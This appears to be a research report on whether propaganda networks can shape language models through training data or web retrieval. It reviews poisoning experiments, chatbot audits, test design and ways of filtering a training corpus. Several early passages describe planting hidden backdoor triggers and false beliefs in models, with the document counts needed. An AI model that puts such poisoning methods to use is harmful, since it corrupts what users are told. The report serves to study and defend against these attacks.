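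The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added a fixed number of harmful documents to the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, but the models otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

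In this experiment, a bigger corpus offered no protection against such attacks. Security researchers had usually described them by the percentage of the corpus that an attacker controls, which suggests that a bigger corpus would help.

Even if 250 planted documents can teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger, 250 articles may not be enough to change its answers about a war. An unusual trigger phrase appears in little or no other text, so the planted documents supply nearly everything the model learns about it, and nothing contradicts them. A model learns about a war from a great many pages that disagree with each other, and a new article has to compete with them. A propagandist also wants to change the answers to ordinary questions, whereas a hidden trigger affects only people who use it.

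Souly and colleagues also caution that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and that more complex ones might need more documents. They did not check whether the trigger would still work after the training that turns a model into a commercial chatbot.

The experiment most resembles propaganda about a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist. If a network invents an event or a name that nobody else mentions, the network's articles may be the only text about it. A small number of articles could then be enough for a model to learn the claim, though nobody has established that the number is 250.

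### How much text it takes to change a belief

Experiments without triggers are better evidence about propaganda than experiments with them. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They planted text that made false comparisons, such as claiming that California is larger than Texas, or expressed arbitrary preferences between products. When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, the models favoured the planted answers more often than models trained without it, even after chatbot training.

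That dose is 100 million tokens, which would come to at least a million for each of the 50 factual and 50 product comparisons. The paper's better-known attack worked at 0.001%, but it made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The team did not test whether the lower dose could instill false beliefs.

The amount of contradicting text also matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, and varied how many of the statements were false.

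| False statements in the extra text | Answers that followed the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The models already knew most of these facts, and the false version gained little when true statements outnumbered it nine to one. The invented network in earlier sections, which reached about 9% of the pages on its subject, would be close to the lowest dose in the table. Its effect can't be read directly from the table, though, because the extra text here contained only these facts, so the models saw them far more often than they would in a normal corpus.

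Models may also favour true answers when true and false ones are equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this tendency but points out a flaw in the usual way of measuring it. Suppose the correct answer appears on 50 pages and five different wrong answers appear on 10 pages each. A model could then favour the correct answer only because it is five times as common as any single wrong one.

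Ordinary mistakes differ from page to page, which gives the correct answer an advantage. The correct answer loses that advantage if 50 wrong pages from a coordinated network all repeat the same story. Many geopolitical disputes also lack a checkable answer for a model to favour. For example, two governments can each tell a consistent story about who has the better claim to a territory.

The plausibility of a claim and the variety of the text supporting it also affect the result. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assumed one false fact. Implanting a fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the main experiments used 40,000. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for its comparison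 models.

The model then applied plausible false facts in related tasks and defended them in an argument with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile. A claim about a recent diplomatic meeting is more like the plausible facts, and if most of the training data predates the meeting, the model has learned little that contradicts the claim.

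Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description. This is a disadvantage for a network that fills its sites with copies and translations of the same articles. A state that controls hundreds of newspapers gets much more varied text, because many writers retell the official story in their own ways.

### Whether later training removes the effect

Experiments have produced different results on how much of a planted belief survives when a model is trained to be a chatbot. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of it from their larger models, but Zhang and colleagues still found a consistent bias after two stages of chatbot training. The two teams used different tuning data, and neither tested a model near the size of a leading system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found lasting effects from text added in pretraining, but that text was about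 how AI systems behave, not about politics.

Continued training on clean text does not reliably help either. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a hidden trigger that switched the model's language. But Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught models false capital cities, then continued training on text that did not mention the affected countries. The number of prompts that drew the false answer rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals did suppress the false answers, which suggests that the text must contradict a false claim to suppress it.

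The same paper includes a test with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a recent Qwen model on text that included 100 short passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the text. They trained other versions with corrected posts or neutral text instead.

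They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The model trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across three training runs, so the exact rate is uncertain.

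This experiment took far fewer documents than Slocum and colleagues needed, but its standard was easier to meet because the model only had to repeat the claim, not defend it. The model also seems to have had little knowledge to overcome, since no version gave the correct figure of 24 charges at the end of training. The 1.76% share is also very high. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, it would be about 100 billion tokens on a single story.

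Only 7 of the 15 answers included the false figure of 183, so searching the answers for that number would have missed more than half of the cases. Others repeated the story with a different figure. One briefing, for example, said police had arrested 13 people for arson. In a follow-up experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" still led to the false claim in 58% of answers.

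## What do audits of chatbots show, and can they reveal a change in training data?

The experiments in the previous section tested how training text affects a model's answers. In an audit, researchers ask a finished chatbot questions and score its answers, usually without knowing what the model was trained on. Most published statistics about propaganda in chatbots come from audits, and they differ widely.

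The best-known figure, a 33% rate of repeating false claims, comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

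About six weeks after NewsGuard published its report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate of answers supporting false claims. They put 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, to four chatbots, asking each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 34 linked to a Pravda site.

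Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a later audit, reported that ChatGPT had linked to R-FBI, which the EU sanctions list describes as a fake human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group, created R-FBI in 2021. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covered further research that found chatbots citing similar Russian propaganda.

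The highest figures, about 70%, come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates the disinformation risk of news sites. In November, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), of a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, published *LLM grooming, measured*, an audit of AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The largest audit is Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), published in the journal PNAS in December.

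| Audit | Questions | Systems and answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Repeating the claim, with or without a mild caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions in English | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeating the claim, even to reject it | 70% and 71% |
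| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 4 assistants, 18,263 answers | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and Ukraine news | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

At least some of the systems in every audit cited web pages, so their answers could come from retrieval as well as from training.

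### What counts as a failure

The scoring rule alone can change a result by a factor of three. Under GDI's rule, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in only 28% of those answers, and Mistral in 48%. If GDI had counted only answers that presented the claim as true, the results would have been about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

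Answers that mix a false claim with a warning are the hardest to score. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes Meta AI's answer about a story that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which never ran it. It came from a video imitating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of the answer, Meta AI added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR classed such answers as muddled and counted them as failures. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

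NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions, and the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from a failure rate whether chatbots have made people worse informed than they would otherwise be.

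### Which questions the auditors chose

GDI chose subjects it expected chatbots to have trouble with. Greene and Shapiro generated questions automatically, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from news reports. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report that answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time even on the propaganda questions, and less often on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

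The higher figures in earlier audits have been blamed mainly on small samples. Small samples make a figure less precise but don't consistently raise it. Choosing questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong does raise it, so the choice of questions probably matters more than their number.

The wording of the prompts matters too. A third of NewsGuard's prompts, 150 in all, came from the imaginary user who wanted misinformation, but its other prompts also drew some of the 151 false answers. One of these, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", assumes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social media app. He never did, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which doesn't assume that the ban happened.

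Audits are harder to compare over time when chatbots change how often they refuse to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises NewsGuard's finding that the rate of false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among only the questions they answered, the 2024 rate was already 26% (18 out of every 69). Nearly half of the rise could therefore have come from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse.

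These percentages don't measure the share of ordinary conversations that contain propaganda. Only the companies know how often people ask about such claims, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

### Citing a source without agreeing with it

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site and reject its claim, or repeat the claim without citing the site. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, these two problems mostly occurred in different chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Google's Gemini produced none of those, but it gave about two-thirds of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support, so Pravda links don't explain the other 17.

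In the Latvian audit, about a third of the Russian-language answers cited a hostile-state source, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the answers as generally factual. They object that the assistants rarely told users that a source was linked to a state. This omission could lend state media credibility even when the answer is correct.

Some audits use a single figure to count both answers that repeat a narrative and answers that cite its sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine. According to Riddle, a website on Russian politics, 18% of the answers contained either traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to the relevant sources. That figure doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

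Lists of citations can also be incomplete. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used. They also tried removing 191 sites from Claude's search results. The number of matched answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to be meaningful. Claude may have found the same claims on other sites.

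### The language of the question

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that chatbots cited hostile-state sources more than eight times as often when questioned in Russian as in Latvian. The Russian-language rate was similar, at 20.9%, for questions about Sweden's 2026 election, so Latvian politics alone can't explain the pattern.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false pro-China claims. Excluding answers to prompts designed to produce misinformation, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The claims were the same in both languages, so the choice of subject can't explain this gap. The figures for single chatbots are much less certain, since each chatbot gave only 20 counted answers per language. For example, Meta AI's rise from 10% in English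 to 25% in Mandarin is a difference of three answers.

These gaps are consistent with the Chinese–English and 37-country comparisons in the previous section, but live audits can't show how much of a gap comes from training, because a chatbot that receives a question in Mandarin often searches Mandarin websites. In one case, Mistral's chatbot correctly said in English that there was no credible evidence of a petition by millions of Taiwanese to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said the petition was real and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

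### Data voids

A "data void" is a subject with few reliable web pages. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but data voids cause the same problem for any chatbot that searches the web.

Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages before it answers, and its search tool picks relevant pages at random. If 5,000 pages from reliable publishers and 50 from a propaganda network cover a subject, the chatbot would read 0.1 of the network's pages on average. With only two reliable pages and the same 50 from the network, that average would rise to 9.6. Real search tools favour established sites, but that helps little when only two of them have covered the subject.

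A propagandist can create a void by inventing an event, since reliable publishers seldom report that something did not happen. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media had reported this, but GDI considers the claim false. Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that gaps in mainstream coverage explain most of the Pravda citations they found. All 34 links came from narrow questions about claims that mainstream media had barely covered, and none came from the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Lin and Blachez found a similar pattern for China. Chatbots repeated 35% of false claims about Taiwan, where local news gets little international coverage, and 20% of those about the West.

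The Latvian audit doesn't fit this explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Data voids may therefore explain why a chatbot cites an obscure network, but not why it cites a well-known state outlet when other sources are available. In Russian-language searches, a tool may rank the state outlet highly because it is large and publishes a lot.

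Alyukov and colleagues also treat data voids as a rival explanation to "LLM grooming". They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared across all kinds of questions. But planted training text should also work best in data voids, so both explanations predict that the links will appear mainly there. Both could also be true, because a network that copies everything from Russian state media will fill many voids whether or not its operator aims at them. The researchers call their study preliminary and acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out a campaign aimed at voids.

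### Why these audits say little about pretraining

Many of the tested claims are too recent for the models to have learned them in pretraining. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February to support a false answer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a US Senate candidate, appeared on 20 October 2026. By 2 November, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its falsehoods. Two weeks is far too short for pretraining, so those answers must have come from retrieval.

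NewsGuard wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though its report also discussed training data. Some press coverage presented the result as a finding about training data, which the audit had not tested. Meduza's headline, for example, was "Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots."

Older claims are no easier to trace, because a company can change its search provider, its filters or the instructions it gives the chatbot without retraining the model. Any of these changes could change an audit's result, and outsiders usually can't see them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute their results mainly to retrieval because citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election. That is good evidence against a last-minute campaign, but a slow campaign that began years earlier could also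 produce a steady rate of citations.

### Designing a test for training data

Researchers have to switch retrieval off to find out what a model learned in training. They can run an open model offline, or use a commercial model through its API without the search tool. Euronews (2025) reported that Mistral linked its chatbot's false answers to differences between assistants with and without web search. Asking the same questions with and without search would measure that difference directly.

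Researchers should use base models where they can, because later training may hide what a model learned earlier. Texty, a Ukrainian data journalism site, and the research group OpenBabylon tested 27 open models partly for a similar reason. *What does AI think about Ukraine?* explains that a commercial chatbot's filters and rules can make its answers differ from those of the underlying model. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to two endings of the same sentence. Word-for-word completion tests can't replace this comparison, because a model can reproduce an article without repeating its claims in other contexts. Researchers should also test the finished chatbot, because that is what people use.

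The main comparison is between versions of a model with successive training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. If a network's topic share rose between two cutoffs and the network's text changed the model, the later version should agree with the network's claims more often. Researchers can measure the topic share in the actual training data when the corpus is open, but for a closed model they have to assume that the corpus changed in the same way as Common Crawl.

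The later version's training data also covers more recent events. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* lists outdated information as a likely cause of distorted answers about the country, so a newer model might repeat Russian narratives less often just because its information is more current. Testing claims about events from before the earlier cutoff avoids much of this problem, but fact-checks published between the cutoffs could still change the answers. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that models may do much better on a false claim once fact-checks of it enter their training data.

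Versions usually also differ in size and later training, so one may be more willing to agree with whatever the user suggests. The test therefore also needs comparison claims that the network does not push but that resemble its claims in subject, age, plausibility and press coverage. If agreement rises equally for both groups of claims, the network's text is probably not the cause.

The Pravda network copies so much that good comparison claims will be hard to find. Its claims have usually appeared first in Russian state media or on Telegram, where the model may have learned them. Researchers could look for claims that state media published and the network did not. They could also invent claims that nobody has published, to test how readily each version of the model agrees with any claim at all.

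Auditors can also check for a training effect by asking the same questions in several languages. If the network's topic share grew quickly in Slovak and hardly at all in Finnish, a training effect should be larger in Slovak. A change in the model's general willingness to agree would be more likely to appear in both languages.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, researchers turn off retrieval and present claims to an earlier and a later version of a model. They collect 1,000 independent answers for each combination of version and type of claim.

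| Agreement with the claim | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the network pushes | 6% | 11% | +5 points |
| Comparison claims | 6% | 9% | +3 points |

The first row looks convincing by itself. The standard error of that five-point rise is about 1.2 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But agreement with the comparison claims rose by three points too, which leaves a difference of two points for the network's text to explain. The standard error of this difference combines the errors of all four measurements:

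√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.11 × 0.89 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 1,000] ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

The difference is only 1.2 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +5.4 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a fairly large one. The researchers would need about 5,700 independent answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the 5% significance level.

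If the 1,000 answers in each group come from 50 claims asked 20 times each, they won't be fully independent, because answers about the same claim tend to agree. The correction from the section on slow rises, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, applies here with *m* = 20. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times as large and the standard error grows to 4.4 points. Asking both versions about the same claims would cancel some of this extra error, but adding new claims would still provide more information than repeating the same ones. Alyukov and colleagues got 32 answers to each of their 13 questions, so a single unusual question could move their overall result by almost eight points.

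Some repetition is still necessary, as Mistral's changing answers about Volnoye show. Researchers should also fix the claims, wording and scoring rules before they see any answers. Otherwise they could easily find a rise in agreement by trying several definitions of it. The people who score the answers shouldn't know which version produced them.

If agreement with the comparison claims had stayed at 6%, the difference would have been five points, or about three standard errors, which would be good evidence that something specific to the pushed claims had changed. To connect that change with the network, the researchers would still have to show that the network's text had entered the corpus and that the rise in agreement was largest in the languages and subjects where its topic share had grown most.

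### Who decides the right answer?

Agreement with a false claim is a reasonable measure when the claim can be checked, such as a claim that a magazine published a certain story. But many geopolitical disputes have no answer that both sides would accept. Lin and Blachez counted phrases such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" separately from false claims, and found them in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. The Taiwan phrase is Beijing's official position on a disputed status, so a fact-checker can't score it the way they would score a claim about the number of signatures on a petition.

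Some auditors don't try to measure bias directly. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted only citations because, it says, there is no universal standard for bias (FDD, 2026). Citations are easier to measure, but they don't show whether a chatbot agrees with its sources.

Other audits choose a standard and apply it openly. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark from the government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute. It ranks models by how well they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. Estonia has good reason to care about this, but such a ranking reflects a government's view of which topics and positions matter. A Chinese or Russian institute could build a similar benchmark and rank the same models very differently.

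Checking facts alone would miss part of the effect, because an answer can get every fact right and still adopt one side's framing. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) scored answers about the Russia–Ukraine war on which side's perspective they were closer to, and on features such as emotional language and the choice of place names. It found that models had stable leanings that standard measures of factual accuracy did not capture.

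A test for a change in training data can avoid part of this problem, because it only needs to measure whether answers moved towards the network's version. Raters could compare an earlier and a later answer and choose the one closer to the network's articles, without deciding who is right. Raters from both sides of a dispute might agree on that choice. The questions should give a date. Otherwise, if Russia captured Volnoye after the earlier model's cutoff, the later model could report the capture simply because its data is more recent.

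## What can be done to the data, and what does each response cost?

An audit can reveal a change in a model only after its developer has paid for pretraining. The people who assemble a corpus can act earlier, while they can still count, label or delete the suspect pages. Their options range from publishing figures, which removes nothing, to deleting every page on a subject. The invented network from earlier sections can serve as a test case for each option. It ends with 40,000 of the 436,000 pages on its subject, or about 9%.

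### Publishing, waiting and removing copies

The mildest response is to record how the source mix changes and publish the record with the corpus. A useful record would give each large operator's share of each topic in every snapshot, along with any change to the filters. This takes staff time and some computing. It doesn't protect a model by itself, but it lets others check the corpus and choose their own response. Such records are rare. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, observed that developers seldom document why they chose their filters or what effect the filters had. Operators can also use a published record to learn which of their sites analysts have found. A corpus builder can limit this by publishing the shares immediately and the domain names later.

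A builder can also hold back pages from newly seen domains until someone has checked them, or until the domains reach a set age, such as one year. This would keep an operator who opens two hundred sites in a week out of the next corpus. It would miss the Pravda network's older sites, some of which date from 2013, and any new subdomain of a familiar domain. An operator could also get around the waiting period by registering domains a year early.

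Most of the pages held back would be harmless. A detector built by He and colleagues flagged only about one in ten newly crawled sites as mostly AI-written. Some of the rest would belong to new local newspapers, or to exiled journalists who had lost their old web address. Their pages could enter a later corpus, so the main drawback is delay. But the delay would affect the newest reporting, which matters most during a war. Checking only new domains that publish on contested subjects would keep the queue short.

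Builders of open corpora already remove duplicates across domains, which catches identical mirrors but misses translations and many paraphrases. There is some evidence that repetition affects models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse that preference. The statements were in the prompt, so the result applies directly to retrieval and only by analogy to training.

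Removing duplicates can also help a network. If 500 newspapers print the same agency report, deduplication may leave only one copy, while a network's forty translations of one article all remain in a multilingual corpus. Keeping the earliest copy and a list of every domain that carried the text would at least preserve the original publisher's version and the evidence of copying.

### Capping one operator's share

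A cap limits how much of the text on a subject can come from one operator. Suppose the builder caps the invented network at 1%. The number of its pages that can stay depends on how many pages everyone else has:

pages kept = cap / (1 − cap) × other pages = 0.01 / 0.99 × 396,000 = 4,000

The builder therefore removes 36,000 pages. The table adds an invented newspaper to show what happens to the other shares.

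| Source | Pages before | Share before | Pages after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 40,000 | 9.2% | 4,000 | 1.0% |
| Largest newspaper | 43,600 | 10.0% | 43,600 | 10.9% |
| All other publishers | 352,400 | 80.8% | 352,400 | 88.1% |
| Total | 436,000 | 100% | 400,000 | 100% |

Every other publisher's share grows by 9%, and none of them loses a page. The cap also works if the network keeps growing, because it removes any further pages the network adds.

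The result depends on knowing who runs the sites. If analysts mistook the network for ten separate operators with 4,000 pages each, each would have 0.9% of the subject, and the cap would remove nothing. Applying the cap to everyone would avoid singling out the network, but it would cut the newspaper to about 3,600 pages. A general cap would have to be much looser, perhaps 10% or 15%, and would then not affect the network.

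A cap on a broad subject can also have little effect on a narrow claim. Suppose the network invented an event and published 50 pages about it, and only two independent pages mention it. Removing nine-tenths of the network's pages at random would leave about five, which would still be most of the corpus's pages about the event.

### Lower sampling weights

A builder can make the training program sample the network's pages less often instead of deleting them. A weight of 0.1 makes its 40,000 pages count as 4,000, so its share again falls to 1%. The pages stay in the corpus, so a later team can undo the decision by changing the weight.

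Unlike a cap, a weight doesn't limit the growth of the network's share. If the network published 400,000 pages, its share would climb back to 9% even with a weight of 0.1. The weight must also account for other steps in the pipeline. In Olmo 3's example, the pages with the best quality scores appear seven times, so a network page in that group would still count as 0.7 of a page.

Weighting sources of doubtful quality works better than simply keeping or blocking them. The weights could come from *Consensus Credibility Scores*, for which the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback averages the judgments of academics, journalists and civil society groups into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 24,118 domains. The raters use very different scales, so Science Feedback first converts their ratings to a common one. For example, every site on one Italian blacklist gets 0 from that rater, and every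 university in a world ranking gets 1. For most uses, Science Feedback recommends sorting domains into five broad bands rather than using individual scores.

The list has less than 0.1% as many domains as there are registered domains in a recent Common Crawl snapshot. The default weight for unrated domains therefore matters far more than the scores. A low default would penalise nearly every small site on the web, while a normal one would let a network escape the penalty by moving to a new domain.

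### Labelling the source

Models normally learn from a page without being told where it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10%, because models trained only on text with site names did badly without them.

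The labels made training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the labels on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a model trained without them on 240 billion. It scored 56.7, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels on the same amount of text. Gao and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but they also found gains at other model sizes and with other corpora.

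The labels also affected the model's accuracy. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Replacing site names with meaningless codes worked too, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A builder could therefore give all of a network's domains the same label.

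Other experiments make the benefit look less certain. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses let a model reach the same test scores with 40% less text, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference to training speed. A reliability label is more like a quality score than an address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels helped models interpret longer prompts but made them worse at interpreting short ones, and many questions to chatbots are short.

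Labels could also make it possible to trace a model's knowledge to its sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every pretraining document an identifier, then trains the model to output the relevant identifier with its answer. A user could then see, for example, that an answer drew on a mirror of state media.

### Does an "unreliable" label keep a claim out?

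A label protects users only if the model learns to give less weight to the text that follows it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and invented aliases for famous people. Each sentence defined an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and began with one of two meaningless tags.

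The first round of training also included questions and answers about the aliases. These always agreed with sentences that had the first tag and always contradicted sentences that had the second. The next round included new aliases with both tags but no questions. The model learned more from sentences with the first tag, so it had learned which tag was reliable.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant. In the first round, the model partly absorbed the sentences with the unreliable tag, even though the answers contradicted them. In one test of the second round, it learned more from sentences with a new tag than from sentences with the reliable tag, a result the researchers couldn't explain. The effect was stronger in larger models, so a leading model might discount bad sources more than the model tested here did.

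*Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar effect with two invented news outlets that disagreed about the behaviour of fictional chatbots. Fine-tuned models learned to repeat the more reliable outlet's answer, even when only 75% of the examples supported that outlet.

In both experiments, the training text contained evidence about which source was right. A corpus has plenty of such evidence about some propaganda, such as a debunked story about a French magazine, but little or none in a data void, where the label would have to work without it. It is still unknown whether a label in pretraining would stop a model from absorbing a network's political claims.

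A builder who relies on labels would also need to leave the network's pages out of the plain text used in the last 10% of training. Otherwise, the model would see those pages without the warning just before training ends.

### Adding independent text

A builder can reduce a network's share without removing or editing its pages by adding text from other publishers. For example, the builder could license newspapers that block crawlers, digitise archives or translate reporting from other languages. The builder can also repeat independent pages already in the corpus. If training uses each of the 396,000 other pages twice, the invented network's share falls from 9.2% to 4.8%.

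Reaching 1% by this route would take about 3.6 million additional pages, nine times as many as the independent publishers have on the subject. That is more than four times the size of Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' whole Montenegrin collection.

Balancing the text takes far fewer new pages when the subject is narrow. If 50 network pages and two independent ones cover an event, 48 new pages would even the count. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models followed the false version about half as often when true and false statements were equal in number as when nearly all were false. The added text has to address the claim, since Tian and Rizoiu found that unrelated clean text did not suppress false answers.

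Translation can provide more text in a small language, but it also brings in another country's choice of subjects and point of view. A builder who adds newspapers from only one side is deliberately changing the mix of sources, as the network's operator did.

### Blocking domains

Blocking a list of domains removes every page on them, including pages published later. It takes little effort, and anyone can check the list. It fails when the operator of a blocked site moves to a new address or when other sites carry the same text. Blocking Chinese state outlets, for example, would probably leave most of the state text in the corpus, because much of it seems to arrive through other publishers.

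Mistakes in the list can do more harm than the network does. The list behind Brandizzi's search probably matched Ukrainska Pravda, so a builder who blocked everything on it might have removed a leading independent Ukrainian outlet from the data. Blocking a mirror also removes official statements and local reporting if the mirror has the only remaining copy.

Blocking state outlets would hurt small languages the most. Blocking all of them, including US-funded broadcasters, would remove more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, and with them much of what a model could learn about the language.

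### What quality filters have removed

Quality filters make similar mistakes even when no one chooses a domain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2022 study in which Gururangan and colleagues found that filters trained to prefer Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Later studies found that standard pipelines also drop minority dialects and languages with little text online, partly because language-identification software handles them badly.

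The way these filters work explains much of this. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, lists 16 filters that corpus builders have used. Some score a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia or another approved collection. Such a filter can't distinguish a carelessly written page from one in a dialect that Wikipedia's editors don't write.

Filters can also have effects that their builders didn't intend. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. Removing low-quality text improved the models' test results, even though it left less text to train on, but it also made their output more toxic. Removing toxic text made the output less toxic but worsened the test results. The most toxic documents had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones, so a builder can't assume that a quality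 filter will remove well-written propaganda either.

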